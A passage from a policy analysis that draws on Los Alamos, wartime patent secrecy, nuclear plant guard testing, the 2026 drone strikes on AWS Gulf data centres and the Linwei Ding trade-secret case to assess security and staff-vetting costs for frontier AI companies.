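These figures cover a halt for both safety and security, so they overstate the cost of security alone. The department's other sites provide a better guide. On 23 July the deputy secretary of energy ordered all of them to stop using the most sensitive classified disks and drives until they had checked their inventories. Almost all resumed within six weeks, at a reported total cost of $13.2 million. Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory with annual costs of more than $1.5 billion, reported $4.7 million of that, or roughly one day's spending. GAO could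 not verify these figures, and some offices reported no cost because they treated the checks as normal work. Even so, the gap between these costs and those at Los Alamos is so large that most of the loss there probably came from stopping everything at once.

The laboratory also reduced the number of classified disks and drives it had to protect. Before the stand-down, it had cut them from more than 80,000 to about 35,000, mostly by moving the data to secure networks. It then cut them to 20,000 and put those in 20 guarded libraries. Yet in October 2006, police searching a trailer home for drugs found classified documents that a contractor's employee had taken from Los Alamos. GAO (2008) still described "the laboratory's inability to account for and control classified information".

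### What secret patents did to later inventions

Los Alamos is one laboratory, and much of the evidence about it comes from people who had a grievance or wanted to protect a reputation. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) measured the effects of secrecy across many organisations. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered about 11,200 patent applications to be kept secret, roughly one in 25. Inventors who received an order could not patent or disclose the invention, and they had no right of appeal. The Patent Office lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945.

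Gross, an economist, identified 8,475 of these applications in government archives, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. He left out Manhattan Project patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

Gross first compared what firms patented before and after the war. If the Patent Office had made all of a firm's wartime applications in a field secret, the firm was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than if almost none had been made secret. The effect was still about 25 points in 1956–60. It was much stronger for small firms. Some firms may have kept inventing but hidden the results. Gross thinks it more likely that they did less research, because if they had been hiding results, large firms should have reacted more strongly.

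The secrecy orders all ended together, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference to measure how secrecy affected other inventors. He compared the secret patents from each year with ordinary patents of the same type and age, and counted how often later patents cited them. Among organisations without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. The difference was greatest in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-up work but did not make people forget the inventions.

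Secrecy also kept products off the market. About one in ten new chemical terms from ordinary wartime patents appeared in du Pont's sales catalogues, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups.

The secrecy orders seem to have kept inventions secret. New technical words from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only after 1945. Gross could not determine how the orders affected American invention as a whole, because the fields with the most orders were growing quickly both before and after the war.

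The results for government research contractors are perhaps the most useful for AI companies. Gross found no clear loss of later patents or citations among them. These contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted people who needed it, and they had the government as a customer. Either advantage could explain the difference. But the result fits Los Alamos, where secrecy did less harm to people who could still talk to each other inside the fence.

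### How much of this applies to AI research

AI experiments can be much shorter than weapons tests, so the same delay slows research more. Los Alamos had six large explosive tests scheduled during its ten-month stand-down, or about one every 50 days. If a new approval rule had delayed each test by a day, the programme would have slowed by about 2%. An AI researcher might run a small experiment in two hours. If each experiment had to wait an hour for approval, a researcher who ran them one after another would complete a third fewer.

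If an experiment takes time *t* and approval takes time *d*, the researcher loses a share *d* / (*t* + *d*) of the experiments they could otherwise have run. Running several at once avoids some of the loss, but not when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A day's wait hardly matters for a three-month training run. The SL5 draft therefore sensibly requires advance approval only for work inside the weight enclave.

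AI researchers also depend on outside software, much of it free and frequently updated. The nearest wartime equivalent is the Chicago laboratory's supply of uranium. Officials put someone outside the laboratory in charge of buying materials, and Szilard wrote that this nearly wrecked the project. He instead privately asked a small company, Brush Beryllium, to try making uranium metal with magnesium. The first few experiments worked, and a college professor soon turned the method into a process that produced two tons a day. A strict list of approved suppliers would have ruled out that attempt. An AI company with an isolated network could keep some of this freedom by letting a few engineers test new software outside the network, then reviewing only the packages that prove useful.

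The harm that Gross found among outside inventors applies less directly to AI companies. Those companies keep many of their training methods from each other, so outsiders already suffer part of that harm. Stricter rules would probably do the most additional harm to university researchers and independent safety testers who now work with the companies. The wartime practice of approving named outsiders would help preserve some of that work.

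AI companies would also find it harder to impose such rules on their staff. In 1943 the scientists at Los Alamos were working to win a war, and no rival laboratory was offering them the same work without the restrictions. An AI researcher who dislikes the new rules can move to a competitor, taking along years of know-how of the kind that compartments are meant to protect.

An AI company also could not afford a stand-down like the one in 2004. The government reimbursed almost all of Los Alamos's costs, disputing only $14.3 million, and the Navy could not take its warheads to another supplier. An AI company would pay for the halt itself and lose customers while it lasted. Its managers would be tempted to ignore a warning, and its employees would hesitate to report a mistake that might stop everyone's work. The Los Alamos employees who falsified their inventory had less reason to fear this,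 because nobody had yet shut down the whole laboratory over a missing disk. A company that wants honest reports should be able to freeze one project or one set of drives while other work continues, as Livermore did at a cost of about one day's spending.

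## Defending against armed attack at nuclear power plants and Gulf data centres

Los Alamos belongs to the government, which paid nearly all of its costs. American nuclear power plants are in some ways a better guide for AI companies, because most belong to for-profit businesses that pay for their own guards. Federal rules require those guards to be able to defeat an armed assault, and a federal agency checks this with mock attacks, a test that AI companies do not have to pass.

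### The attacker a plant must be able to defeat

Since the late 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has defined a "design basis threat", the attacker that every nuclear power plant must be able to defeat. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), NRC analysts study reports from intelligence and law enforcement agencies on what terrorists have done around the world, but gather no intelligence themselves. Twice a year they report to the NRC's five commissioners, who decide whether to change the definition.

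The analysts decide which weapons plants should prepare for by first excluding any that a foreign army would be more likely to use than terrorists. For each remaining weapon, they ask which groups have used it, how often, how easy it is to buy, and whether anyone has used it in a stable country or against a well-guarded target. They are less likely to include a weapon that has been used only in civil wars.

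The NRC added vehicle bombs to the threat that plants must defend against after 1993, when terrorists bombed the World Trade Center and an intruder drove into a nuclear site. In April 2003, in response to the September 2001 attacks, it added more attackers, more kinds of weapon and a bigger vehicle bomb. Plants had 18 months to put the new defences in place.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Design Basis Threat* (2007) publicly describes, in general terms, the attackers that nuclear power plants must defend against. They are willing to kill or be killed, know which equipment to destroy and may have help from an employee. They may come as one group or as several through different entrances, and may use cyberattacks or a bomb carried by boat. The number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bombs are secret. The NRC showed drafts of the secret documents to the Nuclear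 Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, and to two state governments, but not to the public groups that were also commenting on the rule.

Some of those groups wanted plants to prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in September 2001. The NRC refused, partly because an official terrorism report had described the attacks as four separate hijackings. GAO says the number of attackers in the 2003 threat falls within the range of most known terrorist cells. The analysts had considered a larger force but thought the authorities were more likely to discover one before it could attack. That assumption is reasonable, but it makes a plant's safety depend partly on police work elsewhere.

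### Industry influence on the definition

GAO found the process generally logical but was concerned about how the analysts had consulted the industry in 2003. The industry objected that some of the weapons in the draft were too expensive to defend against, or were typical of an enemy state and therefore the government's responsibility. After the meetings, the analysts dropped certain weapons from the draft and decided against including the largest vehicle bomb they had considered. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use against an American plant.

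NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further study of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. They also said they had since separated the analysts' work more clearly from meetings with the industry. GAO concluded only that the process "created the appearance" of industry influence. But Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress that the audit showed inappropriate influence (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*).

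The public evidence does not show which of them was right. GAO advised the NRC to write down how its commissioners decide what is unreasonable for a private guard force to face, and the NRC's position would be stronger if it had done so. Officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. Without criteria, outsiders cannot check the NRC's later statement that cost did not determine the threat plants must defend against.

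Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued in court that the threat nuclear plants must prepare for should not depend on what private guards can reasonably handle. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009.

A regulator that defined a threat for AI companies would probably rely on the industry even more, because few people outside it know how a frontier data centre works or what would disable one. RAND's scale partly avoids this problem by describing attackers before considering what companies can afford, but RAND cannot require anyone to meet it.

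### Mock attacks and their results

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests each plant's security every three years. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes a two-phase inspection. Inspectors first walk around the site, study the guards' positions and play out attacks on a model of the plant. They then write scenarios that target the weaknesses they found, with help from active-duty special operations troops.

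In the second phase, a mock attacking force tries to reach a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. Electronic gear simulates the gunfire and explosives. A second team of guards stays out of the exercise to protect the plant.

Test results have improved greatly since the 1990s. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) reports that the NRC had tested 57 plants under an earlier programme by 1998, and that guards at 27 of them had failed to stop the mock attackers from simulating a meltdown, even though the plants had strengthened their defences before the tests. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long campaigned for stricter nuclear security.

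In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one fuel factory. It rated 30 of them effective, two ineffective and one marginal, meaning that the attackers "destroyed" part of a target set but not all of it. From 2018 to 2025 it rated eight exercises ineffective, an average of one a year. Lyman puts the failure rate at 5 to 10% of the plants tested each year, which fits these figures reasonably well.

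Passing the test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a guard force that would lose one fight in five still has a 64% chance of winning two exercises in a row. The guards also know that a mock attack is coming, and in one inspection GAO saw a lapse that may have given them information about the scenario.

Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings from the NRC's routine inspections of power plants that year, although most of the 61 were minor. The NRC began these cyber inspections only in 2022 and expects the number of cyber findings to fall as the plants' programmes mature. Even so, a company can evidently maintain a large force of armed guards and still struggle to protect its network.

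The tests are about to become less independent. The commissioners have decided that after the current three-year cycle, the NRC will observe one exercise run by the plant's owner instead of running its own (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC will also stop supplying the mock attackers. A first set of changes gives owners more say in the scenarios, which the NRC defended by noting that it still reviews and approves each scenario (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026). Lyman considers the later move to company-run exercises legally dubious because Congress wrote NRC-run tests into law in 2005.

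Lyman's practical objection is convincing whatever the courts decide. An owner who hires both the guards and the mock attackers has an interest in the guards winning. The SL5 draft has the same weakness where it lets a company's own security officer approve its buildings. A guard force that would lose one fight in five would also pass a single exercise 80% of the time.

### Guards and spending

The current rules require at least ten armed responders at a plant. A week has 168 hours, so keeping ten people on duty at all times takes about 42 people each working 40 hours, before allowing for holidays, sickness and training. These figures don't include staff who search vehicles or watch cameras.

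The nuclear industry spent more than $1.2 billion on security improvements between September 2001 and early 2006, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites then operating, according to a Nuclear Energy Institute figure that GAO quotes. The industry had a motive to overstate its spending because it was resisting further requirements. Even so, $18 million is less than a tenth of the nearly $200 million that RAND cited for training Google's Gemini Ultra, so a frontier AI company could afford improvements on this scale.

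The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would relax the rules. It would drop the minimum of ten responders and let each plant determine its own number. Plants could rely partly on the police, or entirely if the commissioners approved. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two, and each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year.

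The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and other matters, would save about $45 million to $52 million a year, or less than $1 million per plant site. Nearly all of the savings would go to the industry. The NRC argues that modern sensors and the guards' good record make some of the old rules unnecessary. This argument is more convincing for lighting and paperwork than for replacing guards with police, because an attack could be over before officers arrived from the nearest town, and the police have no duty to train for defending the plant.

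### The rule about enemy states

Applicants for a nuclear plant licence need not take measures specifically against attacks or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person", under section 50.13 of the NRC's regulations (reproduced in FindLaw's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*). The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted the rule in 1967, when people feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida.

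The NRC does not read the words "or other person" as excusing a plant from defending itself against al-Qaeda, although taken literally they could. In its 2007 rule, it said that the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, not on who sent them. Guards must therefore be able to stop a small team with rifles and explosives, even one paid by a foreign government, but they do not have to be able to stop an air force.

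Companies and critics asked for a clear line between the owner's duties and the government's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered that such a line was "neither possible nor desirable". It expects guards to keep fighting an attacker who is too strong for them, though less effectively, while police and federal forces come to help. It also opposed replacing private guards with soldiers, because a plant would then have two chains of command in an emergency that could damage the reactor.

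The division of duties is clearest for attacks from the air. Private guards can generally carry only weapons that civilians may own, with some exceptions that Congress allowed in 2005. The NRC decided that anti-aircraft missiles were a matter for the military. Even with missiles, a company would have to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire within minutes, and the debris could fall on its neighbours. About 820 public comments asked for barriers of steel beams and cables around the reactors to break up an approaching airliner. The NRC rejected the barriers too, and instead required plants to prepare to keep their fuel cool after fire or explosion destroys large areas of the plant.

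A plant's owner has to stop a limited ground attack and reduce the damage from anything worse, while the government is responsible for stopping planes and armies. But the NRC cannot order the military to protect a plant, and the government may not have stationed any air defences nearby. Lyman writes that al-Qaeda considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York in 2001 and decided against it partly because it believed, wrongly, that the airspace was protected.

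A rule like section 50.13 would make sense for AI companies if it excused them only from defending against military attacks. It should not excuse them from defending against every attack by a foreign state, because states are the main reason to consider military-grade protection. An air force can protect a data centre from bombers, but only the company can stop its administrator from copying the weights for a foreign spy. The NRC's approach of defining the threat by the attackers' methods is therefore a better model for AI than the 1967 wording of section 50.13.

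### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and other Gulf states, as Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports. On 1 March the attacks damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division.

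AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, wrote that drones or missiles had struck all three, but AWS was in a better position to know. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

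AWS first said that unspecified "objects" had started a fire, that the authorities had then cut power to a group of its UAE data centres, and that restoring it would take at least a day, according to the Reuters reporting in Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. By late Monday AWS was warning of a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage.

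AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres that are meant to fail separately. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the strikes took two of the UAE region's three zones offline, and customers lost computing, storage and database services. Banks and payment firms were among those affected. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre failures, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

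### Which protections would have helped

AWS had already spread its UAE region over three zones, which works well against accidents. If each zone has a 1% chance of being down at a given moment, and the failures are independent, two or more will be down together only about 0.03% of the time. The failures are no longer independent when an enemy sends several drones on the same day. Customers needed a copy of their service in another country outside the range of the attack, which a company can arrange for itself.

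Training a frontier model is harder to spread across sites, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. A company can save the model's weights at intervals and keep a copy elsewhere, so that a strike destroys hours of work instead of the whole model. But the company would still have to replace the chips.

Stronger buildings might have limited the damage. A company can pay for reinforced roofs, underground halls and fire suppression that does not soak undamaged machines. But Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that hardening is expensive and may not reliably stop repeated swarms of cheap drones. Losing the cooling system, transformers or generators can also take a large cluster offline. Much of this equipment stands outdoors, so it may be easier to reach than the equipment an attacker would have to disable at a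 reactor. Spare transformers kept some distance away may be a better use of money than thicker walls around the servers.

Air defence could have prevented the damage, but even good defences miss some drones. If Iran sends 20 drones at a site and the defenders have a 90% chance of shooting down each one, two get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 20 is only about 12%. For an even chance of stopping them all, the defenders would need about a 97% chance of hitting each one. The UAE already had American Patriot and THAAD missile batteries, but these are designed mainly for faster and more expensive targets than drones. Using missiles that cost millions of dollars to shoot down drones that cost tens of thousands also favours the attacker in a long war.

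A company could not easily have supplied this defence itself. Governments are unlikely to let a foreign cloud provider fire missiles over their cities. In the United States, federal law has long barred private companies from jamming radio signals or shooting down aircraft, including drones.

### Choosing the country

Building outside the Gulf would have been the surest way to protect these data centres. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centres in their countries. Brookings, whose project has funding from Google's charitable arm, asks which kinds of AI work belong in which countries. The Gulf states offer cheap energy, fast permits and government money for AI companies, while in the United States connecting a large site to the power grid can take years and some counties have stopped approving new data centres.

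Brookings lists several dangers besides bombs. The host country's laws may let its government demand data or changes to how a site operates. A company that has spent billions on a site cannot easily leave, so the host gains influence over the company and perhaps over the US government. Foreign spies may also find it easier to reach the chips, software and model weights. A treaty or contract can reduce some of these dangers, but the host cannot promise that a third country will not attack.

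Brookings has not yet published its comparison of countries and types of work, but it already distinguishes answering users' questions, which works better from a nearby data centre, from training, which can happen almost anywhere. A sensible policy is therefore for a company to keep its training and its most valuable weights at home and run less sensitive models abroad, which sacrifices little speed. If it lost a foreign site, it would lose revenue and hardware but not its most important research.

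A data centre built in the United States instead of the Gulf could still be attacked from the air. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers at bases thousands of kilometres from the front. An enemy could use the same method against an American data centre, but it would have to smuggle in the drones and risk war with the United States. Deterrence by the US armed forces probably protects an American site more than anything the company could build.

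### What a company can buy and what only a state can provide

| Danger | What a company can buy | What it needs from a state |
|---|---|---|
| Small armed team | Barriers, alarms and guards with civilian weapons | Police reinforcements and intelligence on likely attackers |
| Large or military ground force | Time, through stronger doors and more guards | Troops |
| Drones, missiles and aircraft | Stronger buildings and equipment to limit fire damage | Air defence, and legal permission for any jamming |
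| Loss of a whole site | Copies, spare parts and a second site | Protection of the public power grid |
| War in the host country | A site elsewhere | Deterrence and diplomacy |
| Guards who would fail in a real attack | Regular exercises | Independent testers with the power to demand improvements |

Nuclear plants show that private companies can provide armed guards to a high standard when someone tests them. An AI company could hire a similar force without waiting for a law, and would mainly need outsiders to test it with realistic mock attacks. Armed guards would be most useful at sites where thieves could carry away frontier weights or large stocks of chips. They would not have stopped the drone attacks on ordinary cloud sites in the Gulf.

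Air defence is different because a company cannot obtain it with money alone. In a war, a government has to divide its batteries among cities, bases, power stations and data centres, and it may give a company's campus low priority. An AI company should therefore ask its government in advance what protection it would get, and plan its backups in case that changes.

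## The theft of Google's AI chip secrets and the vetting of staff

Guards and air defences don't stop theft by an employee who is allowed in the building. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 14,000 pages of company documents to a personal account before anyone at Google realised what he was doing. His prosecution produced a detailed public record of how an insider steals from a frontier AI company.

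### What Ding copied and how it left Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres where it trains AI models, so his job gave him legitimate access to much of what he took. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the secrets concerned Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They did not include model weights, so a rival could use the documents to build a better data centre but not to run Google's models.

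He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google account. According to The Wire China's report on the trial, a Google security employee testified that the company's monitoring software looked for labels such as a document's author and original folder, and that pasting the text removed them. Google also recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, so if the software had wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, investigators would have had 600 false alarms to check every day.

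The uploads began on 21 May 2022. In June a Beijing startup offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. By July he had taken nearly 600 documents, containing 55 of the 105 trade secrets that prosecutors eventually counted. He spent almost five months in China that winter, helping the startup look for investors, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build AI computing platforms. He did not tell Google about either company.

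Google first noticed Ding's activity in early December 2023, when he uploaded another 66 files. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. It was one in the morning in China, where Ding was, and the investigator had the impression that he was not in the office. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator then closed the case.

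Three weeks later an outsider told Google that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Google only then searched the history of his network activity and found the earlier uploads, 587 days after the first one. The CIA had also learned of the Vault 7 theft only from outside the agency. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

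### The controls that failed

The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) lists Google's security measures, including guards, cameras, badges, two-factor authentication, logs of file transfers and extra limits on the most sensitive documents. Prosecutors had reason to make this list impressive, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. But most of these controls did exist, and Ding got past them with very simple tricks.

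One of Google's checks compared where an employee logged in with where they had used their badge. While Ding was in China in December 2023, an intern swiped Ding's badge at the office in California, and Google failed to flag the mismatch. The intern testified that employees often swiped badges for each other after Google began requiring them to return to the office. Using badge records to enforce attendance gives even loyal employees a reason to falsify them, which makes the records less useful for catching spies.

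Google suspended Ding's account within about an hour of receiving the tip. But the next morning he entered the building on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop before Google locked it remotely.

| Control | How it failed | Stricter rule in the SL5 draft or in government practice |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of uploads | Pasted text lost the labels that the software checked | No network connection to personal accounts |
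| Badge records | An intern swiped Ding's badge | Several proofs of identity in a chamber between two doors |
| Ban on competing work | Ding did not disclose his two jobs | Reports of foreign contacts and travel, limits on second jobs |
| Questioning by an investigator | Google accepted a signed statement | Suspension of access when warning signs appear |

An isolated network would probably have helped most, because Ding could not have uploaded anything from it to a personal account. The cheapest improvement would have been for Google to check on 8 December for earlier uploads, since it already had the logs.

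None of these measures would have erased what Ding had learned. In August 2022 the head of the Beijing startup asked him to tell its engineers about Google's internal library. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. He was partly right, since American law usually lets people take their skills and general experience to a new employer. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, points out that as companies write down their know-how for AI agents to use, a thief can copy more of what used to exist only in engineers' heads.

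### A conviction for theft but not for espionage

Courthouse News reports that in January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the evidence of this was insufficient and threw out all seven espionage counts, but the theft convictions stood, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

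The thefts in the charges ended in April 2023, before Ding applied late that year to a Shanghai government talent programme, promising to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. Business Today (2026) reports that the judge found no proof of the required intent or knowledge during the relevant period. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

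Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the documents or even opened them after the upload, but they said that a product video he showed a Chinese investor was really about Google's technology.

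On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He was also fined $2,500 according to Miller, or $25,000 according to Business Today. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, its backer, the startup investor MiraclePlus, and three related funds (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

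The case is therefore strong evidence about Google's defences in 2022 and 2023, but not about Chinese state espionage. If a disorganised thief who advertised his plans on stage went undetected for 19 months, a trained agent who kept quiet could probably have avoided detection for longer. A sentence of less than a year will do little to deter such an agent.

### What governments do about insiders

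An applicant for an American security clearance fills in Standard Form 86, which runs to more than 100 pages. It asks about homes, jobs, foreign relatives and contacts, travel, debts, drug use and criminal record, often going back ten years. Investigators compare the answers with police, court, credit and government records. For a top-secret clearance they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as colleagues and neighbours. An official then decides whether anything in the file, such as heavy debt or a relative who works for a foreign government, makes the person too risky.

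The government used to repeat the investigation every five years or so for people with top-secret access. It now relies mainly on continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records for new problems. Clearance holders must also report foreign travel and close contacts with foreigners. These reports are supposed to reveal things like Ding's months in China and his job offer from Beijing. A dishonest employee can leave them out, but lying on the government's form is a federal crime, whereas someone who lies to an employer usually risks only being fired.

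In early 2025 the fastest 90% of top-secret clearance cases took about eight months on average, roughly twice the official target of 114 days. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most of the investigations, still had more than 200,000 cases waiting that summer. Adding 5,000 AI company employees would lengthen that queue by only about 2.5%, so the main problem for the companies would be the wait.

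Clearances are also far from reliable, as Schulte and Snowden both held them. Vetting works best against people who already have something to hide when they apply, and is much weaker against someone who becomes angry or greedy years later.

### The SL5 draft's private version

Thiergart and colleagues propose that the company use sensitivity levels instead of clearances. It would assign every position one of five levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights, and review these levels every year.

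Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government form, which the company checks against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. At the two highest levels, it also interviews the employee and references. The duties increase with the level:

- SenL-1 and SenL-2 staff sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring, such as periodic criminal checks.
- SenL-3 staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
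- SenL-4 staff must also give notice of travel and accept that some actions need a second person's approval.
- SenL-5 staff follow special rules for custodians, work under intensive monitoring and accept restrictions after they leave.

The company rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It has to rescreen much more often than the government did under its old five-year cycle, because a private employer has nothing as good as continuous vetting. But Ding took more than half of the stolen secrets within about three months of his first upload. The chance that a rescreening falls within any given three months is 17% with an 18-month cycle and 23% with a 13-month cycle. A rescreening in mid-2022 also might have found nothing, since few people outside the Beijing startup knew of its offer.

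Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is "inherently limited" and may not be enough against the most capable states. They suggest three ways for the government to help: classified contracts, which would let a company's staff apply for real clearances; arrangements to share information; or a new law. Information sharing might be the quickest to start. An intelligence agency that knew a Chinese startup was recruiting at Google could warn Google without clearing any of its staff. But the agency would have to trust Google with the warning, and an employee might lose their job over secret evidence they could not challenge.

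### The price in staff and time

Delays in vetting would cost a company far more than the investigations themselves. Suppose a company hires 100 researchers a year, at $1 million each in pay and benefits, and they work at half their normal output during an eight-month wait for access. The company would lose about $33 million of work. If each investigation costs $6,000, roughly the government's price for a top-secret one, all 100 would cost $600,000. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access with extra safeguards during vetting, which would reduce some of the loss but let people in before the company knows much about them.

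The draft allows only SenL-5 staff to enter a red zone unescorted, which adds the cost of escorts for everyone else. In an office of 200 researchers where 50 have SenL-5, the other 150 would need 30 escorts if each escort can watch five people. At $200,000 each, the escorts would cost $6 million a year. Rescreening all 200 researchers at SenL-5 instead would mean about 185 cases a year and cost $1.1 million at $6,000 a case. This would save the company money, but all 200 could then move around the red zone without an escort.

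The two-person rule adds less cost. Keeping two people in a zone around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least eight or nine full-time employees, and more to cover holidays and sickness. In a busy office, the rule costs almost nothing during the day because colleagues are there anyway.

### What the law allows an employer to do

American employers may not reject people because of their national origin, and they generally may not prefer citizens over refugees or recent permanent residents. Both bans have exceptions for security requirements imposed by the government, such as those in a federal contract. An AI company that chose to let only citizens handle model weights would therefore probably break the law, while a company with a classified contract could be required to do so. People on temporary work visas have less protection, since an employer may decline to sponsor a visa.

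Investigating only the Chinese-born staff would also expose a company to a discrimination claim. The company faces less legal risk if it applies the same checks to everyone in a given job, as it would under the draft's sensitivity levels.

The law also limits the checks. Private employers need an applicant's consent to buy a background report, may not ask most medical questions before making an offer, and with few exceptions may not use lie detectors. They can generally monitor company laptops if staff know about it, but they have far less right to look at private accounts. California, where several of the leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so the draft's restrictions on former SenL-5 employees might do little more than remind them to keep secrets.

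### Whom a citizenship rule would exclude

MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, looked at researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth or so who worked at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures include university researchers and don't measure citizenship, so they give only a rough idea of AI companies' staff. The companies may depend on immigrants even more at the very top. The New York Times reported that the first 11 recruits Meta announced for its superintelligence laboratory in 2025 were all immigrants, and that seven had been born in China.

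Requiring staff to hold a security clearance would exclude permanent residents as well as foreigners on visas, because normally only citizens can get one. Immigrants who have become citizens could apply, but having close relatives in China might delay their application or lead to its denial. Export-control law generally treats permanent residents like citizens, so a rule modeled on it would probably have let in Ding, who had a green card.

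A citizens-only rule would not have stopped Chenguang Gong either. Gong, an engineer with American and Chinese citizenship, transferred more than 3,600 files from a company near Los Angeles, including technology for detecting missile launches, and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. A citizens-only rule would have excluded Peter Williams, an Australian, but a rule barring only citizens of rival states would not have. Williams stole eight secret hacking techniques from an American defence contractor, and the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) connects the theft to a Russian dealer in hacking tools. Schulte and Snowden were American citizens and would have passed either test.

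### Espionage risk against lost talent

People who want tighter limits on foreign nationals argue that China has more influence over its own citizens than over anyone else. Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in April 2026 that China has drawn AI researchers home with generous recruitment programmes and coercion. A researcher with parents in China may be loyal to an American employer and still be unable to refuse a request from the security services. Ordinary vetting cannot detect this risk in advance, because the researcher has done nothing wrong.

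Yet Lohn recommends that the United States attract and keep more foreign researchers, and says that policies that drove them away have already helped China. The best-known example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who lost his American clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communism. He returned to China in 1955 and helped develop its missiles and first satellite, arguably contributing more than any spy has.

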